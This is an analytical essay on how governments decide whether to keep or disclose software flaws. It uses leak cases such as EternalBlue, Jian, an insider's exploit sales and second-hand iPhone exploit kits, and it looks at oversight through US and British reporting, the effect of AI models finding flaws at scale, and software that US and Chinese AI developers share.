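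Where a flaw poses little risk at home, governments would need an agreement to disclose it, and that agreement would be very hard to enforce. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, argued that blanket secrecy about flaws was out of date. But publishing a procedure does not prove that a government follows it, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it had disclosed all the flaws it knew of or secretly kept the best ones.

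## What can go wrong with a flaw that is kept

The break-even calculation for the office router counted only the chance that somebody else would find the flaw independently. But an agency can also lose control of the exploit it has built. A thief can steal it, a target can copy it during an attack, or someone who works for the agency or its supplier can sell it. A leak can do more harm than rediscovery, because whoever gets the exploit has a working tool.

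### The theft of EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. An attacker could use it to take over one machine and then move on to others. The staff who first used it marvelled at its power and the havoc it could cause if it got out, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft, but the agency went on using the exploit for more than five years.

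EternalBlue was both valuable and dangerous because almost everyone ran Windows. One former official called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Another feared that a target would discover the exploit and use it against the United States, leaving the whole Department of Defense vulnerable.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began auctioning stolen NSA tools. Their first release included exploits for Cisco and Fortinet equipment. Fortune (2016) reported that the FBI-led investigators soon discounted both a leaker like Edward Snowden and a break-in at NSA headquarters. The public still doesn't know how the tools got out. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, dates most of the events that followed.

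| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first files |
| 8 January 2017 | They publish a file list showing that they have the "Eternal" exploits |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

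WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, where it locked files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It infected more than 300,000 machines, according to SC Magazine, in about 150 countries. Hospitals, car factories and telephone companies lost access to their files. NotPetya looked like ransomware too, but it destroyed data.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) estimates the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. Itkin and Cohen give only hundreds of millions for WannaCry, so the estimates are very rough. The stolen exploit also didn't cause all of the damage, since NotPetya could use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines. Even so, the $300 million loss in the router example looks small by comparison.

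### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the US government for "stockpiling" flaws that it often could not protect. He compared their theft to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison understates the risk in one respect, because the military would notice a missing missile, but an agency may not notice that someone has copied an exploit.

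The usual reply is that Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, as ThinkProgress pointed out, and that the victims hadn't installed it. Smith partly agreed. He called security a responsibility shared by technology companies and their customers, and told NPR that the industry had to make patching as easy as possible, according to KIOS's *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits On Cyberweapons* (2017).

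That reply puts some of the blame on the owners, but it doesn't clear the NSA. If the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier, The Conversation argued, users would have had far more time to update. Many of the machines that never got the patch would have been scrapped by 2017. Attackers would also have had less to work with, because they would have had only the patch to show them where to look, instead of the finished exploit the Shadow Brokers gave them.

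If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, it would have lost five years of intelligence, and outsiders can't say whether that intelligence was worth the risk. The agency's conduct after the theft is easier to judge. According to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, officials warned Microsoft only after learning that the Shadow Brokers had the tool. Techdirt complained in *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) that the agency seemed to have used the equities process only when it could no longer stop the exploit from coming out.

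Nobody has published the date of the warning. The patch came 213 days after the Shadow Brokers' first files, but only 65 days after the list that mentioned the Eternal exploits. The NSA probably waited far too long if it knew in August which tools it had lost, but it may have acted quickly if it found out in January. Microsoft caused some of the delay by cancelling its February updates and releasing them with the March ones.

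Goodin also notes that NSA officials failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. Silence made sense until the patch came out on 14 March, because a warning would have helped attackers while owners had nothing to install. It made much less sense in the month between the patch and the exploit's public release, when the agency could have urged people to treat the update as an emergency.

The NSA reported a Windows 10 flaw, CVE-2020-0601, to Microsoft in January 2020. The flaw was in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and an attacker could use it to pass off malicious software as a trusted company's product. On the day the patch came out, the NSA publicly urged owners to install it. Researchers published working attacks within days, but by then owners had been warned and could install the patch.

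The two cases aren't directly comparable. The NSA has not shown how long it knew about the 2020 flaw, and a way to forge certificates was probably less useful to its spies than a way into almost any Windows network. The agency may have given up a flaw it didn't need very much.

The CIA lost its tools in the same period. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the agency's hacking files under the name Vault 7, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, of leaking them. The CIA conceded in an internal review that it might never have learned of the loss if a hostile state had taken the files and kept them secret. Both the NSA and CIA leaks came to light because the people who had the files wanted others to see them, which a foreign intelligence service would not want.

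### Copying an exploit from an attack

An agency can also reveal an exploit by using it. The exploit has to reach the target's machine, often across a network where somebody is recording the traffic, and a skilled defender may be able to rebuild it from the recording.

*Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes what was probably such a case. On 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, the Chinese espionage group Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. In both attacks it installed a version of DoublePulsar, a tool that gives secret access to a computer. The tool came from the "Equation Group", the security industry's name for what most researchers believe is the NSA's hacking unit.

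Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar seemed newer than the one the Shadow Brokers later published, and Buckeye never used the control software that came with the published tools. Buckeye therefore probably had a different source and only a few of the tools. Symantec thought the group had most likely watched an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from the network traffic. Buckeye could also have got them from a badly secured server or a rogue insider, but the technical evidence supported these explanations less. In a statement carried by Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec said it had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits from attacks on it and use them against others.

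Buckeye also added a zero-day of its own to what it had copied. The flaw revealed how the target's memory was laid out, and Buckeye combined it with one of the Windows zero-days that the Equation Group was exploiting to install DoublePulsar. Microsoft patched the shared flaw in March 2017 but didn't patch the other until March 2019, after Symantec reported it. Somebody was still using the tools in September 2018, ten months after American prosecutors indicted three alleged members of Buckeye.

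Itkin and Cohen found a similar case in 2021. They showed that APT31, another Chinese group, had copied an Equation Group exploit dating from 2013 or earlier. The exploit gives an intruder who is already inside a Windows computer full control of it. The incident response team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker, caught the Chinese copy, which Itkin and Cohen named Jian, in early 2017. Microsoft patched the flaw that March and attributed the exploit to APT31.

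The mistakes in Jian are strong evidence that it was copied. It contained code for attacking Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The American original included that code because it shared a module with an exploit for a different flaw that did affect Windows 2000. APT31's programmers also left in a note to themselves about an "overflow", a common kind of programming error, although this flaw was not an overflow, so they apparently used the exploit without fully understanding it.

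The risk that others will copy an exploit undermines many claims that a flaw is NOBUS ("nobody but us"). An agency might correctly judge that almost nobody else has the skill to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, but copying a finished exploit takes much less skill. After the first attack, the judgement also depends on whether anyone observed the attack and could copy the exploit.

APT31 had the program files, in versions for both older and newer processors, so it did more than record network traffic. Itkin and Cohen suggest three ways it could have got them. It might have captured them during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target, captured them during an attack on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or broken into the Equation Group's own servers. The last would be theft, but it is hard for anyone outside the agency to tell whether the files were stolen or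 captured.

The earliest date inside Jian is 27 October 2014, more than two years before the patch. During that time, an American board reviewing the flaw would have had no public sign that a Chinese group was using it, perhaps against American companies.

### Sale by an insider

Private companies that sell exploits to governments can lose them too. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells hacking tools to the United States and its close allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. On 29 October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

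Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reconstructs the thefts from court records. Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection. This protected them from outside hackers, but Williams, a trusted manager, could see everything on the network and copy tools to a portable drive. In April 2022 he wrote to the broker, Operation Zero, under a false name and agreed to sell the first tool for $240,000. His contracts were worth more than $4 million in all, of which he collected about $1.3 million. They also included extra payments for updates, so Williams could earn more by finding a way around a vendor's patch.

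The FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024, two and a half years after the first approach, that some of the company's tools had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry, and at the end of it fired one of his subordinates. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. In June 2025 he agreed a price of $500,000 for the eighth tool. He confessed that August, when FBI agents confronted him with the contracts and payment records.

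Williams' lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that his client had chosen those least likely to do harm. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices. The public can't judge these claims, because the government has never named the products the tools attacked. But the US Treasury concluded that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, MeriTalk reported. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. A court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent company $10 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

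A sale like this can leave the equities process relying on a false assumption about who knows of a flaw. Suppose the American board had kept a flaw because it believed only the NSA and one trusted supplier knew about it. From April 2022, that belief could have been wrong without anyone on the board having reason to suspect it.

### Second-hand iPhone exploits

Another case shows how far exploits can spread beyond their first owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, which an attacker could combine in five ways to take over a phone when its user visited an infected website. In February 2025 Google caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals in China were using the full kit on fake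 finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). The idea that Williams sold Coruna is speculation. Google could not establish how the kit had passed from one group to the next, though it suspected an active market in "second hand" exploits.

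An agency that loses an exploit can't end the harm just by getting the flaw patched, because many people keep old phones or put off updates. All of the flaws Coruna exploits had patches by the time Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Intruders still used it in November 2026, when they added malicious code to scripts from Optimizely, a company that helps other businesses test their web pages. The code reached the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom, and sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to Coruna and a similar kit, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The newest software Coruna can attack dates from December 2023.

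### Adding leaks to the calculation

In the router example, the board kept the flaw because it yielded intelligence worth $2 million a month, while a 0.49 percent monthly risk of a $300 million loss meant an expected loss of about $1.5 million a month.

Now suppose there is also a 0.3 percent chance each month that the exploit leaks to a hostile group. The two risks together come to about 0.79 percent:

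300 × (0.0049 + 0.003) ≈ 2.4

The expected loss is now $2.4 million a month, more than the intelligence is worth, and the board should disclose. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because both could happen in the same month, but the difference is tiny.)

The leak risk of 0.3 percent a month is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a leak rate for government exploits. It equals about 3.5 percent a year, or one leak every 28 years on average for any given exploit. Any risk above about 0.18 percent a month, or 2 percent a year, is enough to reverse the decision.

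| Assumptions | Monthly chance of harm | Expected monthly loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery only | 0.49% | $1.5 million | Keep |
| Rediscovery and leaks | 0.79% | $2.4 million | Disclose |
| Rediscovery and leaks, but the agency prevents the harm from half the leaks | 0.64% | $1.9 million | Keep, narrowly |
| Rediscovery only, but twice as many offices now use the router | 0.49% | $2.9 million | Disclose |

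The third row is optimistic because, to prevent all the harm from a leak, the agency would have to notice it, the vendor would have to write a patch, and owners would have to install the patch before anyone attacked. Microsoft released a patch before the EternalBlue exploit became public, but WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of machines.

The calculation also treats each flaw separately, although a thief who gets into an agency's store of exploits is likely to take many at once. The Shadow Brokers published several powerful Windows exploits on the same day. A board that approves keeping 50 flaws one by one, each with a small risk of leaking, may be accepting a small chance that all 50 will leak together. Vendors and system owners would then have dozens of flaws to deal with urgently in the same week.

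### Preparing for a leak

An agency that decides to keep a flaw can write a report for the vendor that same day. The report would explain the flaw, include a way to test for it, and list any settings that block the attack. The agency can also prepare instructions for detecting the exploit, which would help it notice if anyone else started using it. None of this preparation reduces the intelligence the agency collects, and if the exploit leaks, the vendor can start work within hours.

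A vendor that already knows about a flaw can respond even faster. In November 2026, details of a serious flaw in the programming language Java leaked before the planned announcement. Calif, the research firm that had found the flaw, went public early, and the Java developers released fixes the same afternoon, according to Hackaday. Microsoft could not have responded that quickly if the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue without warning in August 2016.

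The agency should tell the vendor as soon as it has good reason to think that an exploit has been stolen or leaked, without waiting for an attack. Under the public text of the American charter, a decision is reopened when an agency finds someone else using the flaw. That rule apparently doesn't cover a theft that has not yet led to a known attack, but adding theft to it would be a small change. Contracts could give suppliers the same duty to report, and someone other than the managers with access to the tools should investigate any loss.

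If the agency discloses flaws whenever it suspects theft, it will sometimes give up exploits that nobody had stolen. A rival could even try to provoke such disclosures by pretending to have stolen tools. The agency can limit this by checking what evidence the supposed thief has shown. For example, the Shadow Brokers' file list of January 2017 contained the names of real exploits, which a bluffer would have been unlikely to guess.

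The risk from a flaw also changes while it stays secret. A serious yearly review would recount the affected machines, since doubling the number of routers doubles the possible loss. It would also count how many people and companies now have the exploit, and how often the agency has used it against targets able to record the attack. A flaw that two NSA engineers knew about in its first year may be known to several allied services and a contractor by its fifth, and copies of the exploit may be stored on a dozen foreign networks.

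## Checking from outside whether the processes work

A yearly review of secret flaws is useful only if officials carry it out. Agencies didn't follow the American process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Nobody outside the government could notice because the policy was secret at the time.

The US government has now released a count of the software flaws it disclosed in one year, and Britain has let an independent inspector into GCHQ. Neither government tells the public how many flaws it keeps.

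### The reporting law and one page of figures

A US law, 50 U.S.C. 3316a, which congress.wiki reproduces, requires the director of national intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted to the VEP, how many of those the government disclosed, and how many flaws agencies left out under the exemptions. The director must also publish a short appendix giving the number of flaws disclosed and how many of those the government knows vendors have patched.

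The law requires reporting but does not oblige the government to keep the VEP or to favour disclosure. An intelligence agency has 30 days to tell the committees about a significant change in how it decides which flaws to submit. That duty would not obviously apply if a president changed how the board votes or made secrecy the default. Jason Healey told Zero Day that it was easy to imagine the Trump administration reversing the default. The law also does not cover agencies that do no intelligence work, such as the Secret Service, which is represented on the board through Homeland Security.

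Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published the first appendix to become public, which he had received in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records 39 flaws that the government disclosed to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023, which ended that September. Agencies first submitted 29 of them that year. The board had reviewed the other ten in an earlier year and decided to keep them secret.

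The office gave the number of patched flaws as "unknown", saying that the intelligence agencies don't collect it. That is odd, because under the charter the disclosing agency is supposed to follow up with the vendor. Agencies may be following up case by case without anyone adding up the results. One analyst could probably check the 39 flaws against vendors' published updates in a few days. Without that check, Congress can't tell how many of the disclosures led to a fix.

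According to Zero Day, the office should have published appendices going back to 2018, but by early 2025 it had released only the one for 2023.

### Why 39 disclosures don't give a disclosure rate

Outsiders can't calculate the disclosure rate without knowing how many flaws agencies submitted, and that number is in the classified report. The board disclosed 91 percent of the new flaws submitted in fiscal 2023 if there were 32 of them, but only 10 percent if there were 290. Even the higher rate could be misleading, because some flaws are exempt from the process. If agencies submitted 32 flaws and kept another 30 out of the process under agreements with partners, the government would have disclosed fewer than half of the 62 new flaws it knew about.

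The NSA claimed a disclosure rate of 91 percent in 2015. Zero Day notes that the government has said it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews but has not given the numbers behind the claim. The ten reversals in 2023 allow a rough test of that claim.

Suppose the total number of kept flaws stayed the same that year. The board disclosed ten flaws it had kept earlier, so it must have kept at least ten new ones. It also disclosed 29 new flaws straight away, so agencies would have submitted at least 39 new flaws, and the share disclosed straight away would have been at most 74 percent. If the board did disclose 91 percent straight away, it kept only about three new flaws while disclosing ten old ones. It might have done that for a year, perhaps to clear out flaws that were losing their value, but it would eventually run out of old flaws to disclose.

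The numbers also fit if officials count a flaw as disclosed no matter how late they disclose it. Then 39 disclosures and four retentions would make 91 percent. But a flaw the NSA had used for six years before reporting would count the same as one it reported within a week. A government could truthfully claim a rate above 90 percent and still have left the public exposed to many of those flaws for years.

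Nobody has published how long the government held the ten flaws or why the board changed its mind. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to advise the government, inferred that in every earlier review the board had thought the risk too low to justify no longer using them. If hackers had since found some of the ten, the number they found would give the public its first direct evidence of how often others rediscover flaws the American government keeps. The government could release that number without identifying any of the products.

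Wyden's office would also like to know how often the board is unanimous, how often the agencies that hack outvote the ones that defend, and how many decisions are made on appeal. Those figures would help show whether the defensive departments have much influence. Even if the board discloses nine flaws in ten, it may only be approving what the NSA recommended, and the departments of Commerce and Energy may never have won a contested case.

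### How many flaws the NSA keeps

At the Defcon hacker conference in August 2016, Healey asked the audience whether the NSA's stockpile held thousands, hundreds or dozens of flaws. Most people chose hundreds, and hardly anyone chose dozens. Healey then argued for dozens, based on interviews, public documents and budget information, Fortune reported. Healey had also expected hundreds and had only "moderate confidence" in the lower number.

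Outsiders can't tell from budget figures how many flaws the NSA holds. The agency reportedly spent $25 million on zero-days in 2013, which would buy 50 exploits at $500,000 each or 250 at $100,000. It also finds flaws itself, and some of the flaws it buys don't stay usable for long.

RAND's study of a private group of exploit developers gives some reason to think that the estimate of dozens is too low. As many as about 120 of the group's 207 exploits may still have worked when the study ended. The NSA has far more money and staff, so it would be surprising if it had only a few dozen. The comparison is loose, since some of the surviving exploits probably attacked outdated software.

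Healey's estimate is also ten years old and covers only the NSA, not the CIA or the FBI. Even an exact total would be a poor measure of the danger, because thirty flaws that included the one behind EternalBlue would put far more people at risk than 300 in products few people use.

### What the British inspectors have found

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff can examine GCHQ's individual decisions, a kind of access that outsiders in the United States lack. They visited twice in 2019 and reported evidence of careful decisions about single flaws, but asked how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all its decisions over time. That risk matters because GCHQ could lose many exploits in one theft. The inspectors also wanted decisions to refer to the NCSC's assessments of cyber risk where relevant.

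The inspectors' other main concern was oversight by the foreign secretary, who has a legal duty to consider the public interest in secure telecommunications. A minister can hardly do that without knowing which flaws GCHQ has decided to leave unpatched. The inspectors asked GCHQ to consider how ministers could oversee the process better, and expected it to send the foreign secretary a first annual report.

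In 2020 the inspectors told GCHQ to keep better records of its decisions. It did, and by the following year the records contained everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision, according to IPCO's *Annual Report 2021*. At an inspection in January 2022, the inspectors again found that the process was working effectively and producing reasoned decisions. IPCO's *Annual Report 2022* adds that the senior oversight committee was getting more detailed written updates before its meetings.

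That inspection also raised a new question about how GCHQ, which runs the process for the whole government, dealt with flaws that other public bodies discover or acquire. The inspectors asked GCHQ to explain and promised to report on its progress the next year. In their findings for 2021 and 2022, they did not say whether GCHQ had begun to assess the combined risk of the flaws it keeps.

These results are fairly reassuring, and the improvement in record-keeping shows that GCHQ responds to criticism. But a well-documented decision can still rest on a bad estimate. GCHQ might record, with good reasons, that nobody else is likely to find a flaw for five years, and then see a criminal group use it after six months. The inspectors could test GCHQ's judgement by comparing its past predictions with the flaws that others later found. They mention no such comparison in these findings.

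Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee provides another check. In late 2022 GCHQ told the committee about an incident that had prompted an investigation. The public account is so heavily redacted that it is hard to tell what happened. According to The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges*, GCHQ concluded that under its equities process it had "no option" but to take some step because of an unacceptable cyber-security risk. The committee was worried about how GCHQ recruits and vets its staff. An insider may have compromised a secret flaw and forced GCHQ to disclose it, but this is only one guess.

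The home secretary gave the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. Starting with its report for 2024, IPCO has also dropped the separate chapter on each agency. The Commissioner says inspections are as rigorous as before, but readers no longer have a GCHQ chapter that shows how the equities process performed that year.

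Inspectors also depend on ministers and agencies to hand over documents. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner's office got them only in September 2024. The assessments don't appear to have concerned software flaws, but the foreign secretary is also the minister responsible for GCHQ.

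### An auditor for the American stockpile

The closest American equivalent of the Commissioner might be the inspector general of the intelligence community, who investigates the intelligence agencies from inside the executive branch. Gaudion (2024) proposes in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* that this office audit the flaws the government keeps. Early attempts in Congress to write the VEP into law failed, and legislators settled for reports. Gaudion thinks an auditor would be a better check than more reports to Congress or the public.

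The board's members see only the flaws that agencies submit, but an auditor could compare a list of the exploits in the NSA's tools with the secretariat's records. If a flaw were missing from the records, the agency would have to show that the rules exempted it. One of Gaudion's worries about the current process is that agencies read the submission rules differently, and the same comparison would expose that. The auditor could also find out how many disclosed flaws vendors had patched.

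An audit would also avoid the conflicts of interest of giving software companies a seat on the board. Its main weakness is limited independence, because a president can remove an inspector general and the agencies could classify most of an audit's findings. The office would also have trouble examining flaws held by a law enforcement agency outside the intelligence community. Still, Americans would learn more about the quality of the decisions from a one-page public summary like IPCO's than from the number 39.

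### The NSA's trials of Mythos

Each of these checks would be harder if AI greatly increased the number of flaws. By the spring of 2026 the NSA had become one of about 40 organisations with early access to Mythos, and it was testing the model on Microsoft software. Curry (2026) writes in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that the model's speed and efficiency impressed the officials who described the trials to Bloomberg. The officials didn't say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew about any of them. It is also unclear whether any part of the government has used Mythos for attacks.

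Microsoft also had access to Mythos. If the model found a flaw that the NSA was already keeping, the agency had good reason to expect that Microsoft would soon find it too. The NSA would have had to submit a new flaw to the board, unless it quickly disclosed the flaw as the product of security research. But if Microsoft had already found the flaw, the NSA wouldn't have had to submit it, because the charter exempts flaws that the vendor knows about.

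That rule causes little trouble when vendors patch quickly. But in April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. The model was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could fix them, and managers told engineers to assume that the rest of the world would catch up by 31 May. Until Microsoft patched a flaw, an agency that had also found it could have used it without asking the board. As a vendor's backlog grows, so does the number of usable flaws that the VEP doesn't cover.

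### A thousand flaws a year

Mythos found 231 serious flaws in one product in one month, about six times as many as the US government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. If agencies used such models to search for flaws and submitted 1,000 a year, the board would face about 83 at each monthly meeting. The table is based on the assumptions that agencies disagree about one flaw in ten and that the board spends a four-hour meeting on those cases alone.

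| Flaws submitted a year | Flaws per monthly meeting | Contested flaws per meeting | Time for each contested flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | One every other meeting | A whole meeting |
| 1,000 | 83 | 8 | About half an hour |
| 10,000 | 833 | 83 | Under 3 minutes |

Half an hour may be enough for senior officials whose experts have prepared the options, so the board might be able to handle 1,000 flaws a year. The departments beneath it would struggle sooner. They would receive about four flaws every working day and have five business days to respond to each, so the Department of Energy would have about 20 open cases at any time and would have to find out for each whether power companies use the product. A department that can't keep up will probably start accepting whatever the submitting agency recommends.

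The yearly reviews add to the board's workload. If the board kept 100 of the 1,000 flaws submitted each year and none left the stock, it would have 400 old decisions to review in the fifth year. Including new submissions, it would have to consider about 117 flaws a month.

The board could reduce its work by skipping flaws that look minor, but it could then miss some very dangerous ones. In October Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said that most minor flaws "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. But he also said that CISA staff had used a leading AI model on a flaw that seemed only to let an attacker disrupt a service, and the model found a way to use it to run the attacker's code.

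It would be safer to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency argued within, say, ten days for keeping it secret. The charter already makes disclosure the default, and a deadline would leave most of the work to the agency that wants secrecy. But vendors would get hundreds more reports while still behind on the old ones. The government would then have to start counting patches and tell vendors which flaws to fix first.

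Healey and Daniel want the VEP changed because they expect AI to find a large number of flaws, and they call for "moving beyond" the process in the subtitle of their September 2026 essay. They point out that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor. Daniel's support for change is especially significant because he publicly defended the process while running it at the White House.

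There is a good case for replacing at least some individual reviews with general rules. When flaws are plentiful, an agency that gives one up can often find another, and so can an attacker whose flaw gets patched. Keeping or disclosing a single flaw then makes less difference to intelligence or security, but a careful review takes just as long. A rule might require agencies to disclose every flaw in hospital equipment or common office software unless the president approved an exception. The board could then spend its meetings on unusual cases. But a general rule would sometimes require agencies to disclose a flaw worth keeping, and they would have a reason to argue that their best exploits fell outside it.

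### Gold Eagle and the wait before disclosure

The government's main public answer to the flood is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it launched in July 2026. According to the law firm Wiley, the Treasury runs it with CISA and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The executive order behind it directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, find and confirm flaws itself, and help get the most important patches out first. Outside reports go to Carnegie Mellon's VINCE platform, where software sorts them for analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, who decide which ones to take up with vendors.

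Critics question whether Gold Eagle is needed and whether it can do the job. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor argues that private companies already do this work well and that the government should restaff CISA instead of creating something new. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the vendor first. Others object that the Treasury has little experience with this work and few ties to the researchers who find flaws.

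Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could be valuable if it weeds out false and duplicate reports and gets fixes to everyone who needs them. But she warns that the coordination centre has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Gazlay said in October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI to help sort them. If the sorting works, the shortage of analysts may matter less.

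Long waits would make a breach of the database more harmful. Moussouris points out that hackers could learn of flaws in many products from one break-in, without attacking each company. Tyler Fordham of the consultancy Dark Wolf raised the same worry at the launch, in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. The thieves would get reports rather than finished exploits like those the Shadow Brokers took, but AI can now turn some reports into exploits very quickly.

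A report could also be useful to American spies while it waits, because the government may know about a flaw that the vendor doesn't. Officials don't seem to have said whether reports to Gold Eagle enter the VEP. The VEP's charter mainly concerns flaws that the government discovers, so it might not cover a report from a company. The NSA is part of one of the three departments and agencies that run the clearinghouse, but it is unclear whether its hackers could read the reports.

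The government could settle this by promising to disclose every valid report that outsiders send, as Britain's NCSC does. Intelligence agencies would lose little, since most people who find flaws could go straight to the vendor anyway, and researchers would have more reason to trust the clearinghouse. The agencies would lose much more if the promise also covered flaws found by the government's own models. Without that broader promise, those flaws should go to the board under the charter's plain wording, unless the government discloses them quickly as security research.

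## Whom a fix reaches, and what a rival does with early notice

When a vendor fixes a flaw, the patch goes to every customer, including those in rival countries. The patch helps a rival's AI developers only if they run the product. China's developers use much of the same software as American ones, but not all of it. The Chinese government can also learn of a flaw before a patch exists, which matters to anyone considering warning a Chinese company early.

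### What American and Chinese developers both run

A thief who wants a model's weights can get in through any of several layers of software and equipment. The leading developers don't publish full lists of what they run, so parts of this table are inferred from what suppliers sell and which open-source projects are popular.

| Layer | Probably shared | Mainly Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Linux kernel | Parts that Chinese companies add to Linux |
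| Virtualisation and containers, which separate the programs on one machine | KVM, Kubernetes, Nvidia's container toolkit | Control software written by Chinese clouds such as Alibaba's |
| Chip drivers | Nvidia's | Huawei's, for its Ascend AI chips |
| Server-management firmware, which lets staff repair a server remotely | Firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers | Huawei's, for its own servers |
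| Network edge devices | Some foreign firewalls and routers | Chinese firewalls and routers |
| Model-serving software, which runs a trained model for users | vLLM, an open-source program | Versions adapted to Huawei chips |

China is moving its state agencies from Windows to domestic operating systems, most of which are built on Linux, according to The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment*. The change leaves Chinese and American office computers with less software in common, but it may increase the software that Chinese offices share with American AI developers, whose servers mostly run Linux.

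Which chip drivers a developer uses depends on which chips it can get. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips in 2024 and would have needed Nvidia's drivers. Huawei's chips need Huawei's software, which hardly any American developer has a reason to install. A Chinese company that uses both kinds of chip is exposed to flaws in both companies' software.

The two countries probably have the fewest products in common at the network edge. In 2021 ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* reported that Chinese banks and other sensitive organisations had to buy Chinese-made security products wherever possible. A leading AI laboratory might well count as sensitive. These products also have plenty of flaws. The Chinese security company QiAnXin counted 218 publicly disclosed flaws in Chinese-made software in the first half of 2025, and its *2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告*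 (2025) singles out office systems and network devices.

A patch for a shared program doesn't automatically fix modified copies of it. DeepSeek has said that it built its serving software by heavily modifying a copy of vLLM. When a vLLM patch comes out, someone at DeepSeek has to notice it, work out whether the company's version still has the flaw, and adapt the fix.

### One Nvidia patch for both countries

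In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit, which lets programs inside containers use Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies often rent one machine to several customers and use containers to keep them apart. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the flaw let a malicious container break out and take full control of the machine it ran on.

A customer could carry out the attack with a three-line configuration file and a malicious code library, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. The toolkit would load the library during a setup step that had full control of the machine. The attacker could then read other customers' data, including any AI models stored there.

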